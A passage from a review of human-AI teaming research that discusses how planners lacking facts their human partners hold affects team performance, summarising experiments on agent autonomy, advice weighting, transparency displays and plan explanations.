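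Sometimes the human uses a term that the planner's model lacks. Suppose she knows there is gas in the west corridor and assumes the robot's model includes this, but the model has no term for gas. The formal setting combines the terms of both models, so "gas in the west corridor" is a statement that is in her version of the robot's model but not in the planner's actual model. If the statement made the robot's route look wrong, the explanation could be to remove it from her version. She would learn something true and valuable, that the robot takes no account of gas, but if she concluded that the corridor had no gas, someone could be killed. The robot could give this explanation only if someone had already supplied it with her model, including her term for gas.

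The robot arm of Besch and colleagues can at least report a missing term. When a user asks about a toy pineapple that isn't in its database, it says it doesn't know the object. But the user may be unable to fix this, because teaching the robot a new type of object or skill often takes an expert.

Sometimes the planner makes a distinction that its human partner does not. Systems that learn from data often develop internal representations that don't correspond to any human word. Sreedharan and colleagues describe methods in which the system learns to translate these representations into terms that people have agreed on.

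If neither side has a term for the missing fact, they cannot translate or compare it. For example, an agent may keep leaning on a button that neither it nor its human partner knows about. Their models would match, and in a dialogue like the one Dennis and Oren describe, they would correctly conclude that they agree. The team can discover the button only when something happens that neither model predicts. Somebody then has to investigate, name the button and add it to the planning model.

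## Experiments that measure what the gap costs a team

To measure directly how much a knowledge gap hurts a team's performance, researchers would compare teams whose planner has a certain fact with teams in which only the human partner has it. Experiments with planners seldom make this exact comparison. Two of them varied how much the machine decided for itself, and in most of the work on private information, people correct a prediction instead of a plan.

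### More autonomy and more opacity

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) wanted to show that making a machine teammate more independent can eventually hurt the team. They predicted that as an agent took over more decisions, it would take less work to direct, but its actions would be harder to follow, a problem they call opacity. At some level of autonomy, they expected the opacity to cancel out the benefit of the lighter workload.

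Johnson and colleagues tested this with a computer game in which nine rooms contain coloured blocks. A person and a software agent must deliver blocks to a drop zone in a given colour order. Each controls a character, sees only the blocks in the room it is in, and can't see the other. The researchers programmed the agent to make no mistakes and to remember everything it had seen, so that any trouble would not come from people trusting a faulty machine. The agent reported when it had finished a task and told its partner nothing else.

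Twenty-four students played one game at each of four levels of autonomy:

- Level 1: the person gives every basic command, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block.
- Level 2: one command covers several steps, such as going to a room and entering it.
- Level 3: the person names a colour to find, and the agent chooses where to search.
- Level 4: the person tells the agent once to achieve the goal, and it decides everything else.

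Two of the predictions clearly held. As autonomy rose, players gave fewer commands and ranked the agent as less demanding, but they also felt less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next.

The prediction about performance is harder to judge. Average completion time improved with autonomy and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of the players (20 of 24) did not have their fastest game at level 4, but with four games each, chance alone would give 75% (18 of 24). The experiment was probably too small to settle the question. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from game to game, while a typical error added about 30 seconds. If the 160 seconds is a standard deviation, the average difference between two levels has a standard error of about 46 seconds with 24 players, so a 30-second loss could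 easily go undetected.

The errors are more informative. At level 4, both partners sometimes carried a block of the same colour, which wasted one partner's time. This hardly ever happened at the other levels, where the agent didn't choose its own blocks. The agent also blocked its partner's way into a room far more often at level 4. Teams lost ten blocks, five at level 4 and three at level 1, but these are too few to draw much from. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the players chose level 3 and 17% chose level 4. They also preferred to play again with the level 3 agent, and this preference was statistically significant.

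The level 4 agent played perfectly but still had a knowledge gap, because it didn't know which colour its partner had already picked up. If it had known, it would have fetched a different colour. A message such as "I have the red one" would have been enough, but the game gave neither side a way to send it. Johnson and colleagues didn't test a level 4 agent that could exchange such messages, so the experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from opacity and how much from the person's loss of control over who fetched what.

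### A rescue robot that didn't know about the doors

*Plan or not* describes a rescue experiment in which only the human partner learned which doors were blocked. About half of the nineteen students worked with a planning robot, which went ahead with its own choice if they stayed silent. The rest worked with the same robot without a planner, which waited for them to choose. The planning robot also did three runs alone.

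They made several predictions about the planning robot, and about half of them held.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| It makes a more natural teammate. | People rated it higher for trust, likability and effectiveness. |
| It lowers mental workload. | It took up less of people's time, but they reported the same workload. |
| It lowers people's awareness of where the robot is and what it is doing. | No significant difference. |
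| People step in less and less. | True for most of the run, but they stepped in more as time ran out. |

The experimenters estimated from the attention each robot needed that one person could handle 2.3 robots with a planner or 1.66 robots without one. That corresponds to spending roughly 43% of the person's time on each robot with a planner and 60% on each robot without one.

The awareness result is weak support for the article's suggestion that showing people the robot's recommended action helps them keep track of it. The article reports a p-value of 0.67, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.08. With only 19 people, a result like that can't rule out a real difference.

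Teams with the planning robot reported on more rooms than teams whose robot had no planner. People who knew about the blocked doors but had the robot without a planner did no better than the planning robot did alone with its outdated map. In this building, the lack of a planner apparently hurt performance at least as much as the missing facts. This may be partly because the robot without a planner stood still whenever its partner was busy with a puzzle. However, according to the article, the two robots differed in how much they did automatically as well as in their ability to plan.

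The experiment doesn't show how much the missing facts hurt the team's performance, because no robot started with the correct map. The article also doesn't report how often the planning robot pushed against a blocked door. Each mistake probably did little harm, since every room behind a blocked door had another entrance.

People also became more comfortable with the planning robot. The article treats this as a success and discusses it under the heading of complacency, the word the NTSB used for the operator's inattention in the Tempe crash. A person who silently lets more and more actions go ahead saves time if the robot's map is right, but if the map is outdated, they will sometimes approve a trip to a blocked door by saying nothing.

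### Facts spread across a team

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, varied what the machine knew. They used a hidden profile, a task in which each member's own facts favour the wrong choice and only the pooled facts reveal the right one. For example, three panel members might all know the same four good points about candidate A, while each knows a different two of candidate B's six good points. Each member would favour A by four points to two, although their pooled facts favour B by six to four.

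In the experiment, 81 teams of students had up to half an hour to choose a pilot for an airline. Twenty-five teams had three people. Another 28 had three people and a ChatGPT-based teammate that had all the facts. In the remaining 28, the chatbot replaced one person and had only some of the facts, as a human member would. The teams had to work out for themselves how much the chatbot knew.

Teams with the fully informed chatbot chose more accurately than the all-human teams, but teams with the partly informed chatbot did not. The gap in the chatbot's knowledge therefore made a difference, though the groups also differed in how many people took part in the discussion. A fully informed chatbot also spares the team from having to pool its facts, which people find difficult in this task even without a machine.

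Mistrust was part of the problem. Zercher and colleagues had reasoned that people are suspicious of a fact that only one member has, because nobody else can confirm it. Every fact from the fully informed chatbot matched something that a person on the team had read. The partly informed chatbot had facts that nobody else could confirm, and the team needed them to find the right candidate. People trusted this chatbot less, even though its facts were correct.

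### The closed bridge

When the person has the private information, she has to decide how to combine it with the system's answer. Suppose a navigation system predicts a 30-minute trip. The driver has heard that a bridge on the route is closed, which adds 20 minutes. The system has no record of this but is otherwise right, so the trip will take 50 minutes. The driver thinks the normal trip takes 24 minutes and adds 20 for the bridge, so she guesses 44. She then averages her guess with the system's prediction and expects a trip of 37 minutes.

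The average includes only half of the 20 minutes she knows about. It also includes half of her six-minute underestimate of the normal trip, so she ends up with 30 + 10 − 3 = 37. Giving her own guess more weight would help, but no average of 30 and 44 can reach 50. Adding the missing 20 minutes to the system's figure would give her the right answer.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naive advice weighting. People give the system a constant weight *w*, whether or not they know something it lacks:

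final prediction = *w* × system's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own prediction

Using a constant weight makes the driver's estimate worse whether the bridge is closed or open. When it is closed, the weight keeps her too close to the system's figure. When it is open, she has no information to add, but averaging in her own guess of 24 lowers a correct prediction of 30 to 27.

In an online experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, learning which inputs the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, even when its workings stayed hidden. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information cut errors by 34%.

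*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes another way to get the same information, which is to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. It proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that this makes predictions more accurate when human judgement contains random error. In the bridge example, the driver says 44 when asked how long the trip will take, which includes her mistake about the normal trip, but she says 20 when asked only how much to add for the bridge, which leaves that mistake out.

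But she can answer that question only if she knows what the system has included. On an unfamiliar route, she couldn't tell whether the 30-minute prediction already accounted for the closure. If it did, adding 20 minutes would make a correct prediction 20 minutes too high. If *p* is again the probability that the system lacks the fact, adding 20*p* minutes gives the smallest expected squared error, so a driver who considers both cases equally likely should add 10 and expect 40. That is close to the naive average of 37, so some of what looks like careless averaging may be a reasonable hedge by people who can't see which facts the system used. A list of the system's inputs would help them by moving *p* towards zero or one.

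### House prices with some facts hidden from the model

Telling people what a model lacks didn't help in every experiment. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, asked 664 people to predict the prices of 24 houses. After each of their first 12 predictions, participants learned the true price. They saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model had only five of those facts and lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish.

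One of the three conditions was a control without any prompts. In another, people read once, at the start, which three facts the model lacked. In the last, they also saw a reminder with every house, and the three facts were highlighted.

People beat the model in all three conditions, by about $17,800 per house on average. The advantage was $17,500 without prompts, $15,600 with the single prompt and $20,200 with constant reminders, but neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy overall. The constant reminders did lead people with more experience of browsing houses to rely more on a combination of the model's prediction and the facts it lacked, while similar people in the other conditions often used their own approaches. One participant who had read the single prompt gave the missing information as a reason to ignore the model.

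The control group may have had little left to learn. Its members had the same eight facts on one screen and saw twelve true prices, and the model lacked the same three facts every time. Some of them worked out for themselves to go above the model's prediction when a house had good ratings. Holstein and colleagues think reminders might matter more if people had to look through many more facts.

The single prompt made less experienced people less accurate. People can know that the model lacks a fact without knowing how much the fact matters. The type of heating, for example, would have improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other facts already contained most of the same information. During training, both kinds of prompt led less experienced people to give the type of heating more weight. They had stopped doing so by the test, presumably because they had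 seen from the true prices that it didn't help.

Another house-price experiment, with 101 participants, used photographs as a less structured kind of private information. The AI had each house's address, size and number of rooms. About half of the participants saw the same facts, and the others also saw a photograph. Everyone made a prediction alone, then saw the AI's and adjusted it. The table gives the average errors.

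| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person adjusting the AI's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The human-AI pair beat the AI by about $15,000 when the person had the photograph. Without it, the pair's advantage was $3,000, which could have been due to chance. People who were much worse than the AI on their own could still improve its predictions when they had a fact it lacked.

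The pairs left much of the photograph's benefit unused, though. It cut people's own errors by about $51,000 but the pairs' errors by only $12,000. Picking the closer of the two predictions for every house would have brought the average error with photographs to about $101,000. That is the best result that choosing between the predictions could achieve, and nobody could do it without knowing the prices.

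Feedback can teach people where a system goes wrong as well as which facts it lacks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied people who had to decide when to accept an AI's recommendation and when to override it. Teams did better when the AI's errors followed a simple rule, and when it erred consistently under that rule. Holstein's experiment met both conditions, since the same three facts were always missing. A map that happens to lack one closed bridge gives the driver no pattern to learn, and she may discover the omission on the only trip where knowing about it would have been useful.

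### Beating the better partner

Advice from an AI can improve a person's decisions and still leave the pair performing worse than the AI alone. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone therefore define synergy as when the group "performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone" (quoted in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). On average, combinations did worse than the better partner alone. They tended to gain when the human was the better partner and to lose when the AI was. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) starts from the average result and examines what information each side leaves unused.

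Those experiments predate the AI systems people use today. The average is also a poor guide to how a team will perform when one side has a decisive fact. Later work has looked more closely at why people combine their judgement with an AI's so badly, and when combining the two is worth trying.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied radiologists who had AI predictions to help them. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. Unless they could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

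Overlap is the reverse of the bridge problem. Suppose the driver knows that rain will add ten minutes, and the system has already included them. If she adds another ten, she counts the rain twice. A person who can't see what the system knows can make both mistakes on the same trip, leaving out half of the bridge and counting the rain twice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out what this means for the value of teaming up. Let λ be the share of information that the human and the AI have in common, and τ_A the AI's capability. Above a threshold τ_aug, the AI is good enough to help a person who makes the overlap mistake. Above another threshold, τ_auto, the AI does better without her. The pair can beat both partners only if

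τ_aug(λ) < τ_auto(λ)

When the overlap is less than one half, the pair outperforms either partner working alone for every AI capability up to τ_auto. With more overlap, an AI that is too weak misleads the human more than it helps her. As λ grows, τ_aug rises and τ_auto falls, so the useful range between them shrinks and can disappear. A human partner therefore adds most when she knows things the AI doesn't. If she misuses the AI's advice badly enough, a better AI can still make her contribution a net loss.

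A newer experiment on fact-checking also supports dividing the work. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

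That policy would work badly for an unrecognised gap such as the closed bridge. Because it automates confident cases, it would leave the trip to the navigation system without any input from the driver. The policy may suit fact-checking but still fail in a team where the human's main contribution is news that hasn't reached the planner.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that a team also can't measure whether working together helps until it knows the outcomes. It adds that current definitions don't specify how well an advantage must hold up when the data or the way people work changes. A pair that did well last year may have done so on trips without closed bridges, and its advantage may not last when a bridge closes.

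### From predictions to plans

The block game and the rescue task involved sequences of actions in which the partners could get in each other's way or waste a trip. The pilot task was a single joint choice. The experiments on house prices, demand, medical images and fact-checking involved separate judgements, so a mistake about one house did not affect the next.

Naive weighting may work differently in a plan than in a prediction. Using half of a fact brings about half of the correction in a prediction, but a robot has to choose one corridor or the other. Suppose the west corridor takes two minutes longer than the east one, and driving to the rubble and back wastes five minutes before the robot can start west. If there is rubble, going east first takes seven minutes longer than a clear trip east, so the robot should go west when the probability of rubble is above 2/7, or about 29%. If a report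 from its human partner raises the robot's estimate to 30%, the robot takes the right route even though it has heavily underweighted the report. At 25%, it still goes east, and the report doesn't help. An experiment that measures average prediction error can't show which of these would happen in a real team.

In planning, correcting the answer also helps less than supplying the fact. The driver who adds 20 minutes gets an accurate prediction for a poor route. If she told the system about the bridge before it planned the trip, it might find another crossing and get her there in 35 minutes, which is 15 minutes sooner. The interventions that improved people's adjustments to demand forecasts would not save her that time. They apply to someone estimating whether a plan will finish on time, but much less to someone who could still change the plan.

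A person on a planning team also needs to know what information the system already has, because she has to judge that before she can decide whether to speak or how much to adjust. It is still uncertain how much this knowledge would help the team. In the prediction experiments, people usually had the missing facts on the screen. A human partner with a radio has to think of the fact herself, at the right moment, while doing something else. Holstein's model lacked three facts out of eight, so a short notice could list them. A planning model could be missing any number of facts about a damaged building, and nobody could list them all for her.

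## Experiments with displays that show a planner's reasoning and uncertainty

A display can show which facts a planner used, although nobody can list every fact it lacks. A human partner who reads the display may notice that a fact is out of date, or that something she has just heard is missing. The US Army Research Laboratory has run many of the experiments on such displays, mostly with students supervising simulated military vehicles. In the most useful experiments, participants received news that was not reflected in the software's advice, so the researchers could see whether participants caught the mistake.

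### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define agent transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their model has three levels, taken from a theory of situation awareness in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. The last column of this table applies the levels to the robot in the lobby, with an invented forecast.

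| Level | What the display shows | The robot in the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and plan | "Going to the stairwell by the east corridor" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The east corridor is shorter, and the floor plan shows it as clear" |
| 3 | Its predictions, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Arrival in one minute, 99% likely" |

A plain list of actions covers only the first level. The levels don't have to build on one another, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the plan and its predicted outcome. That would be a bad choice in the lobby, because it would omit the line about the floor plan, the only one that could alert the human partner to the robot's mistake.

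Chen and colleagues want operators to accept an agent's suggestions when they are right and override them when they are wrong. They don't expect transparency always to increase trust, because an operator should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. An operator who trusts the agent too much can make an error of commission, by following a suggestion despite signs that it is wrong, or an error of omission, by missing a problem because the agent didn't raise an alert.

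### Choosing between two plans

In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence, so a participant who always followed the agent would have been right five times out of eight.

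Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. Mercado and colleagues contrast this result with earlier research, in which operators performed better but had more work and responded more slowly.

In a later experiment from the IMPACT project (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), participants defended a base with unmanned vehicles (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*). One display showed only a map with the vehicles and their proposed routes. Another added the agent's reasoning, and a third added both its reasoning and the uncertainties in its plans. Participants performed better with the more transparent displays and did not report significantly more workload, but this time they took longer to respond.

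Overall performance combines two skills, accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Someone who accepts four of five good plans and rejects one of three bad ones makes five correct choices. If a better display leads her to accept all five good plans, her total rises to six, but she still accepts two of the three bad ones.

Stowers and colleagues also found better trust calibration, meaning people's trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. This is encouraging, but better overall performance doesn't by itself show that people became better at noticing when the planner lacked information they had.

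### A convoy with an unreliable adviser

RoboLeader is a software agent that manages a team of robots for a human supervisor. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with RoboLeader, each with 60 participants. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles along a planned route through a simulated town. Map icons marked possible dangers, such as bombs or dense fog. When the convoy approached one, RoboLeader recommended a different route, which the participant accepted or rejected. Over three half-hour missions, 12 of RoboLeader's 18 recommendations were right.

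Participants also received text messages from a commander. Some confirmed that a danger was real, while others reported that it had passed and the planned route was safe. Participants therefore had the information they needed to reject the six bad recommendations, but they had to pick it out from messages meant for other units while answering questions and watching camera feeds for threats.

Each experiment had three groups of 20. The first group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation, the second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible bomb, and the third also saw how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the planned route. In the second, it also showed them on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes and included each danger's importance (high, medium or low).

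| Dangers on the map | RoboLeader's message | Bad advice accepted (of 6) | Good advice rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route only | Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| Planned route only | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| Planned route only | With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| Both routes | Recommendation | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
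| Both routes | With reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| Both routes | With reasons and age of reports | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, people who saw only the recommendation accepted more than half of the bad advice, and six of the 20 accepted all of it. People who also saw the reason accepted about a fifth of the bad advice. They accepted almost as much of the good advice as the first group, so the reason helped them tell good advice from bad rather than just making them more suspicious.

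The reason gave participants very little new information about the town, because the map already showed the same danger, but it did show which fact RoboLeader had based its advice on. If the commander had reported that the danger was over, participants could compare that report with the reason and see that RoboLeader was relying on outdated information. They could not do this with a recommendation alone.

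Wright and colleagues call accepting bad advice complacent, which may be unfair to some participants. The researchers had told everyone in the first experiment that the alternative route was at least as safe as the planned one, so someone who had lost track of the commander's messages had a sensible reason to accept the advice.

Knowing about both routes, even without any reasons, reduced the number of cases in which people accepted bad advice from 3.25 to 1.00, but increased the number in which they rejected good advice from 0.85 to 3.75. With 2.25 fewer wrong acceptances and 2.9 more wrong rejections, the change is worthwhile only if accepting bad advice does at least 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. Adding the reason in the first experiment was a much better trade-off, as it prevented 2.11 wrong acceptances and added only 0.25 wrong rejections.

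Wright and colleagues suspect that the map in the second experiment encouraged people to reject advice. It showed one piece of information about the planned route and two about the alternative, which gave people more grounds for objecting to the alternative. All three groups averaged just over 13 correct decisions, compared with the 12 they would have made by accepting all the advice. The type of message made no significant difference to how much bad advice people accepted. They accepted it in only one case in six on average, so the reasons had little room to reduce that further.

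### Why one more detail made people less critical

In the first experiment, adding the age of the report raised the acceptance of bad advice from 1.14 cases to 2.65, almost as high as with no reason. This is surprising, because an old report should make people more suspicious. It also weakens the case for having a planner state where its facts come from.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded people, but the measurements give this little support. Compared with people who saw only the reason, those who also saw the age of the report rated their workload no higher, felt less time pressure, and took about as long to decide.

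The researchers' other explanation is that a report's age was ambiguous. They had told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of a bomb could mean that someone had probably cleared the bomb by now, or that it was still a threat after six hours. A participant who couldn't decide between these may have left the choice to RoboLeader.

This explanation fits the results better, but it rests mainly on one comparison between two groups of 20. Wrong acceptances were also more common in the second experiment when the display showed the age of the reports (1.50 against 0.90), but that difference could be due to chance. Nobody tested a group that had learned how to interpret the ages.

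A clearer message, such as "This map dates from before the fire and shows no damage," might avoid the problem. With "Map age: six hours," the lobby robot's human partner has to work out what may be wrong with the map while she is busy with something else.

In the first experiment, people who saw only the reason caught the most bad advice but gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability, so a designer who relied on users' opinions would not have chosen the best display. Their average trust score was 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 61.6 for people who also saw the age of the report. Perhaps they trusted RoboLeader less because they had noticed more of its mistakes.

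Decision time is an unreliable guide to complacency. Wright and colleagues treat quick decisions as a possible sign of it, but in the first experiment, the group that made the fewest wrong acceptances also made them fastest, taking about six seconds on average compared with eight in the other groups.

### What showing uncertainty adds

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. It chooses its own route and displays its plans, surroundings and resources as icons. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant used four versions of the display while watching for threats. The simplest version showed the robot's current state and goal. The other three added, in turn, the main reason for its actions, its predictions, and marks for uncertain information.

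When the display included predictions as well as the reason, people understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its actions better. Marking uncertain information brought no further improvement. Trust was highest for the display with predictions but no uncertainty, but adding uncertainty lowered it only slightly, and the difference was not significant. Workload was the same for all four displays.

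*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier experiment with the same robot, in which three groups, totaling 45 students, each used a different display. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about the situation. The later experiment compared each person's results across several displays, which removes differences in ability between people and makes a small effect easier to detect. The two experiments also used different display designs, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

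Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report two other studies in which trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce trust and make a system seem less usable.

Lower trust would not necessarily be a fault. If an agent's first plan is wrong in three missions out of eight, people should trust it less in those three. A single rating at the end of a session can't show whether they did. Someone who becomes slightly more doubtful about every mission catches fewer mistakes than someone who becomes very doubtful about those three, but both give the same lower rating.

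### Whether a display can reveal an unrecognised gap

The lobby robot's model assigns no uncertainty to the east corridor, so its display would show a confident forecast of an easy trip. Marking uncertainty elsewhere could make the display more misleading. If the robot usually marks doubtful corridors in yellow, its human partner may assume that the robot has checked any unmarked corridor.

This risk limits one argument for showing uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, showing uncertainty can increase people's trust in a less reliable system, because they come to believe that the system knows its own limits. That belief is reasonable for gaps that the planner recognises, but it gives the human partner another reason to stay silent about gaps that the planner misses.

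Showing the planner's reasons is more promising, because it can expose a mistake that the planner hasn't detected. The same article describes a hypothetical agent that reports basing its plan on three constraints. An operator with access to intelligence that the agent lacks can see that one constraint doesn't matter and tell the agent to ignore it. RoboLeader's bad advice in the first experiment was a mistake of this kind, since it depended on a danger that had passed, and the message named that danger.

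A false fact on a list is easier to notice than a missing one. The lobby robot may give "shortest route" as its reason for going east, which is true but doesn't mention rubble. Its human partner would have to realise that the robot should have considered whether the corridor was blocked, and that it had no information about this. She might if she was already thinking about the rubble, but a correct reason could also reassure her.

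A display that lists the planner's assumptions could make such a gap easier to see. The line "east corridor assumed clear, no report received" would give the human partner a specific statement to correct. The list would have to be short, or she would stop reading it. It could start with assumptions that no sensor has checked and that would change the route if false.

This works only for conditions the planning model represents. A designer could add a general note that the robot doesn't check for gas, but someone would first have to think of gas.

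The RoboLeader experiments don't show how well people notice facts the planner is missing, because RoboLeader's reasons matched the dangers on the participants' map. The experiment by Mercado and colleagues comes closer, since outside information sometimes made the agent's first choice wrong. But its participants could have improved their overall performance just by accepting more good plans. It is therefore still uncertain whether showing a planner's reasons makes people notice what the planner has left out.

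All of these agents also asked for a decision, which gave participants a reason to look at the advice. Participants could make errors of commission but had few chances to make errors of omission. If a robot goes ahead unless its human partner objects, she may not look at its reasons at all.

### From the laboratory to a working team

RoboLeader was wrong in one of every three recommendations, a much higher error rate than people would accept from most working planners. Suppose a planner makes one bad plan in a hundred, and its users reject good and bad plans at the same rates as the people who saw RoboLeader's reasons in the first experiment. They would have an 81% chance of catching the bad plan, but they would also reject about nine of the 99 good ones, which is about eleven good plans rejected for every bad plan caught. Users would probably respond by rejecting fewer plans, both good and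 bad, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

The participants in both RoboLeader experiments were about 21 on average, trained for an hour and a half, and had to pass a test before they started. Soldiers with more experience of intelligence reports might know how to interpret a six-hour-old one, so showing them a report's age might do less harm, or even help. Experience could also make things worse if they had learned to rely on similar software. The experiments can't settle this, but they show that briefly training people on what each symbol means doesn't ensure that they can use the symbols.

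Response times may matter more outside the laboratory. In the RoboLeader experiments, the simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged the advice, so taking longer to decide did no harm. Decisions took about eight seconds in the first experiment and eleven to thirteen in the second. A few extra seconds would hardly matter to a mission planner with hours to review a plan. But the crew of flight 965, who accepted a new approach to Cali after a four-second exchange, might not have read a list of reasons.

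Reading a display also takes attention away from other things, and a workload questionnaire may not detect this. In the second RoboLeader experiment, the people who saw the most information, including the planner's reasons and the ages of the reports, spotted about 40 threats on the camera feeds, while the other groups spotted 45 and 48. Yet they did not report a higher workload. A display can therefore improve decisions about the plan while making its user more likely to miss something elsewhere.

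Finally, the participants had only two options, so when RoboLeader was wrong, rejecting its advice and keeping the convoy on its planned route was always right. Chen and colleagues list another possible outcome, in which an operator correctly rejects an agent's plan but replaces it with another wrong one. For example, the lobby robot's human partner could spot the false line about the east corridor but send the robot back to wait for help, even though it had enough charge to reach the stairwell by the west corridor. To choose well, she would need to see the robot's information about the alternatives as well as about its proposed plan.

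## Experiments with explanations, questions and corrections before execution

A display shows everyone the same information, whether or not it answers their questions. A person who doubts a plan may want to ask for an explanation, propose an alternative, or tell the planner that one of its facts is wrong. Most experiments with these methods have measured whether people understood or liked a correct plan, and only a few gave people mistakes to find.

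### Explaining routes on a faulty map

Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation on people in a 2018 follow-up to their theory, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Both studies used maps of a building after a disaster, with rubble in some corridors.

In one study, 22 people played the robot. They saw the true map, with a route on it, next to a teammate's faulty map. They had to mark changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the route would work and that no other was better. The twelve people given no further instructions mostly passed on every difference between the maps. The other ten, who were told to use as little information as possible, mostly gave only the changes needed to make the route the best one. The full lists were short and nobody had a time limit, so people may have seen no reason to be selective unless told to.

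Like the lobby robot's human partner, these people knew something their teammate didn't. But they could see their teammate's map, whereas she has to guess what the robot's map shows. Their success at choosing the relevant facts is a reason to let her see the robot's map too.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander, who had the faulty map, and the robot had the true one. For each of 12 routes, players decided whether it was the best route or just one that worked. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong answer lost 20, and skipping a route left the score unchanged. Players could give up 5 points for an explanation, given as changes to their map. A right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation made up for the lost points if it raised the chance of a right answer by just over 7 percentage points.

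Players who bought explanations mostly answered correctly. On some maps, the explanation showed that the route worked but not that it was the best one, and players generally noticed this. They were evidently checking the explanations against the map.

Players asked for fewer explanations when the route was the best one on their own map. They still asked for one about a third of the time, even though such routes cost the robot, on average, about three times as much as its own best ones.

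The players were cautious partly because they had been warned that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route. None of the routes was impossible, and the robot's map was always right, so players could safely believe everything it told them. The study shows that people can follow a correct robot's reasons, but it doesn't test whether they would catch a robot's mistake. To test that, the researchers would have had to give players information that the robot lacked, such as a report of fresh rubble, and then show them a route through the rubble.

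### Asking "why this and not that?"

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. In about 90% of them, people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type of question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a particular action at all.

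Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by replanning. Their software turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the planning model, runs the same planner again, and shows the old and new plans side by side. In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, are moving pallets. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, long before Jerry needs it, and a user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom is in the way when Jerry needs to reach the shelf, and the work finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original. A user who had forgotten that two robots can't occupy the same spot can now see what she had overlooked.

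In tests with randomly generated questions, finding an answer typically took less than four seconds longer than making the original plan, although the planner found no answer within the time limit for 86 of the 840 questions. On harder problems, the new plan was sometimes better than the original, and in one case it was a third shorter, so a question can show that the planner searched poorly as well as that the user misunderstood something.

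A fact that the planner lacks is harder to expose this way. If Π is the planner's problem and φ is the user's constraint, every plan for the restricted problem Π × φ is also a plan for the original one:

plans(Π × φ) ⊆ plans(Π)

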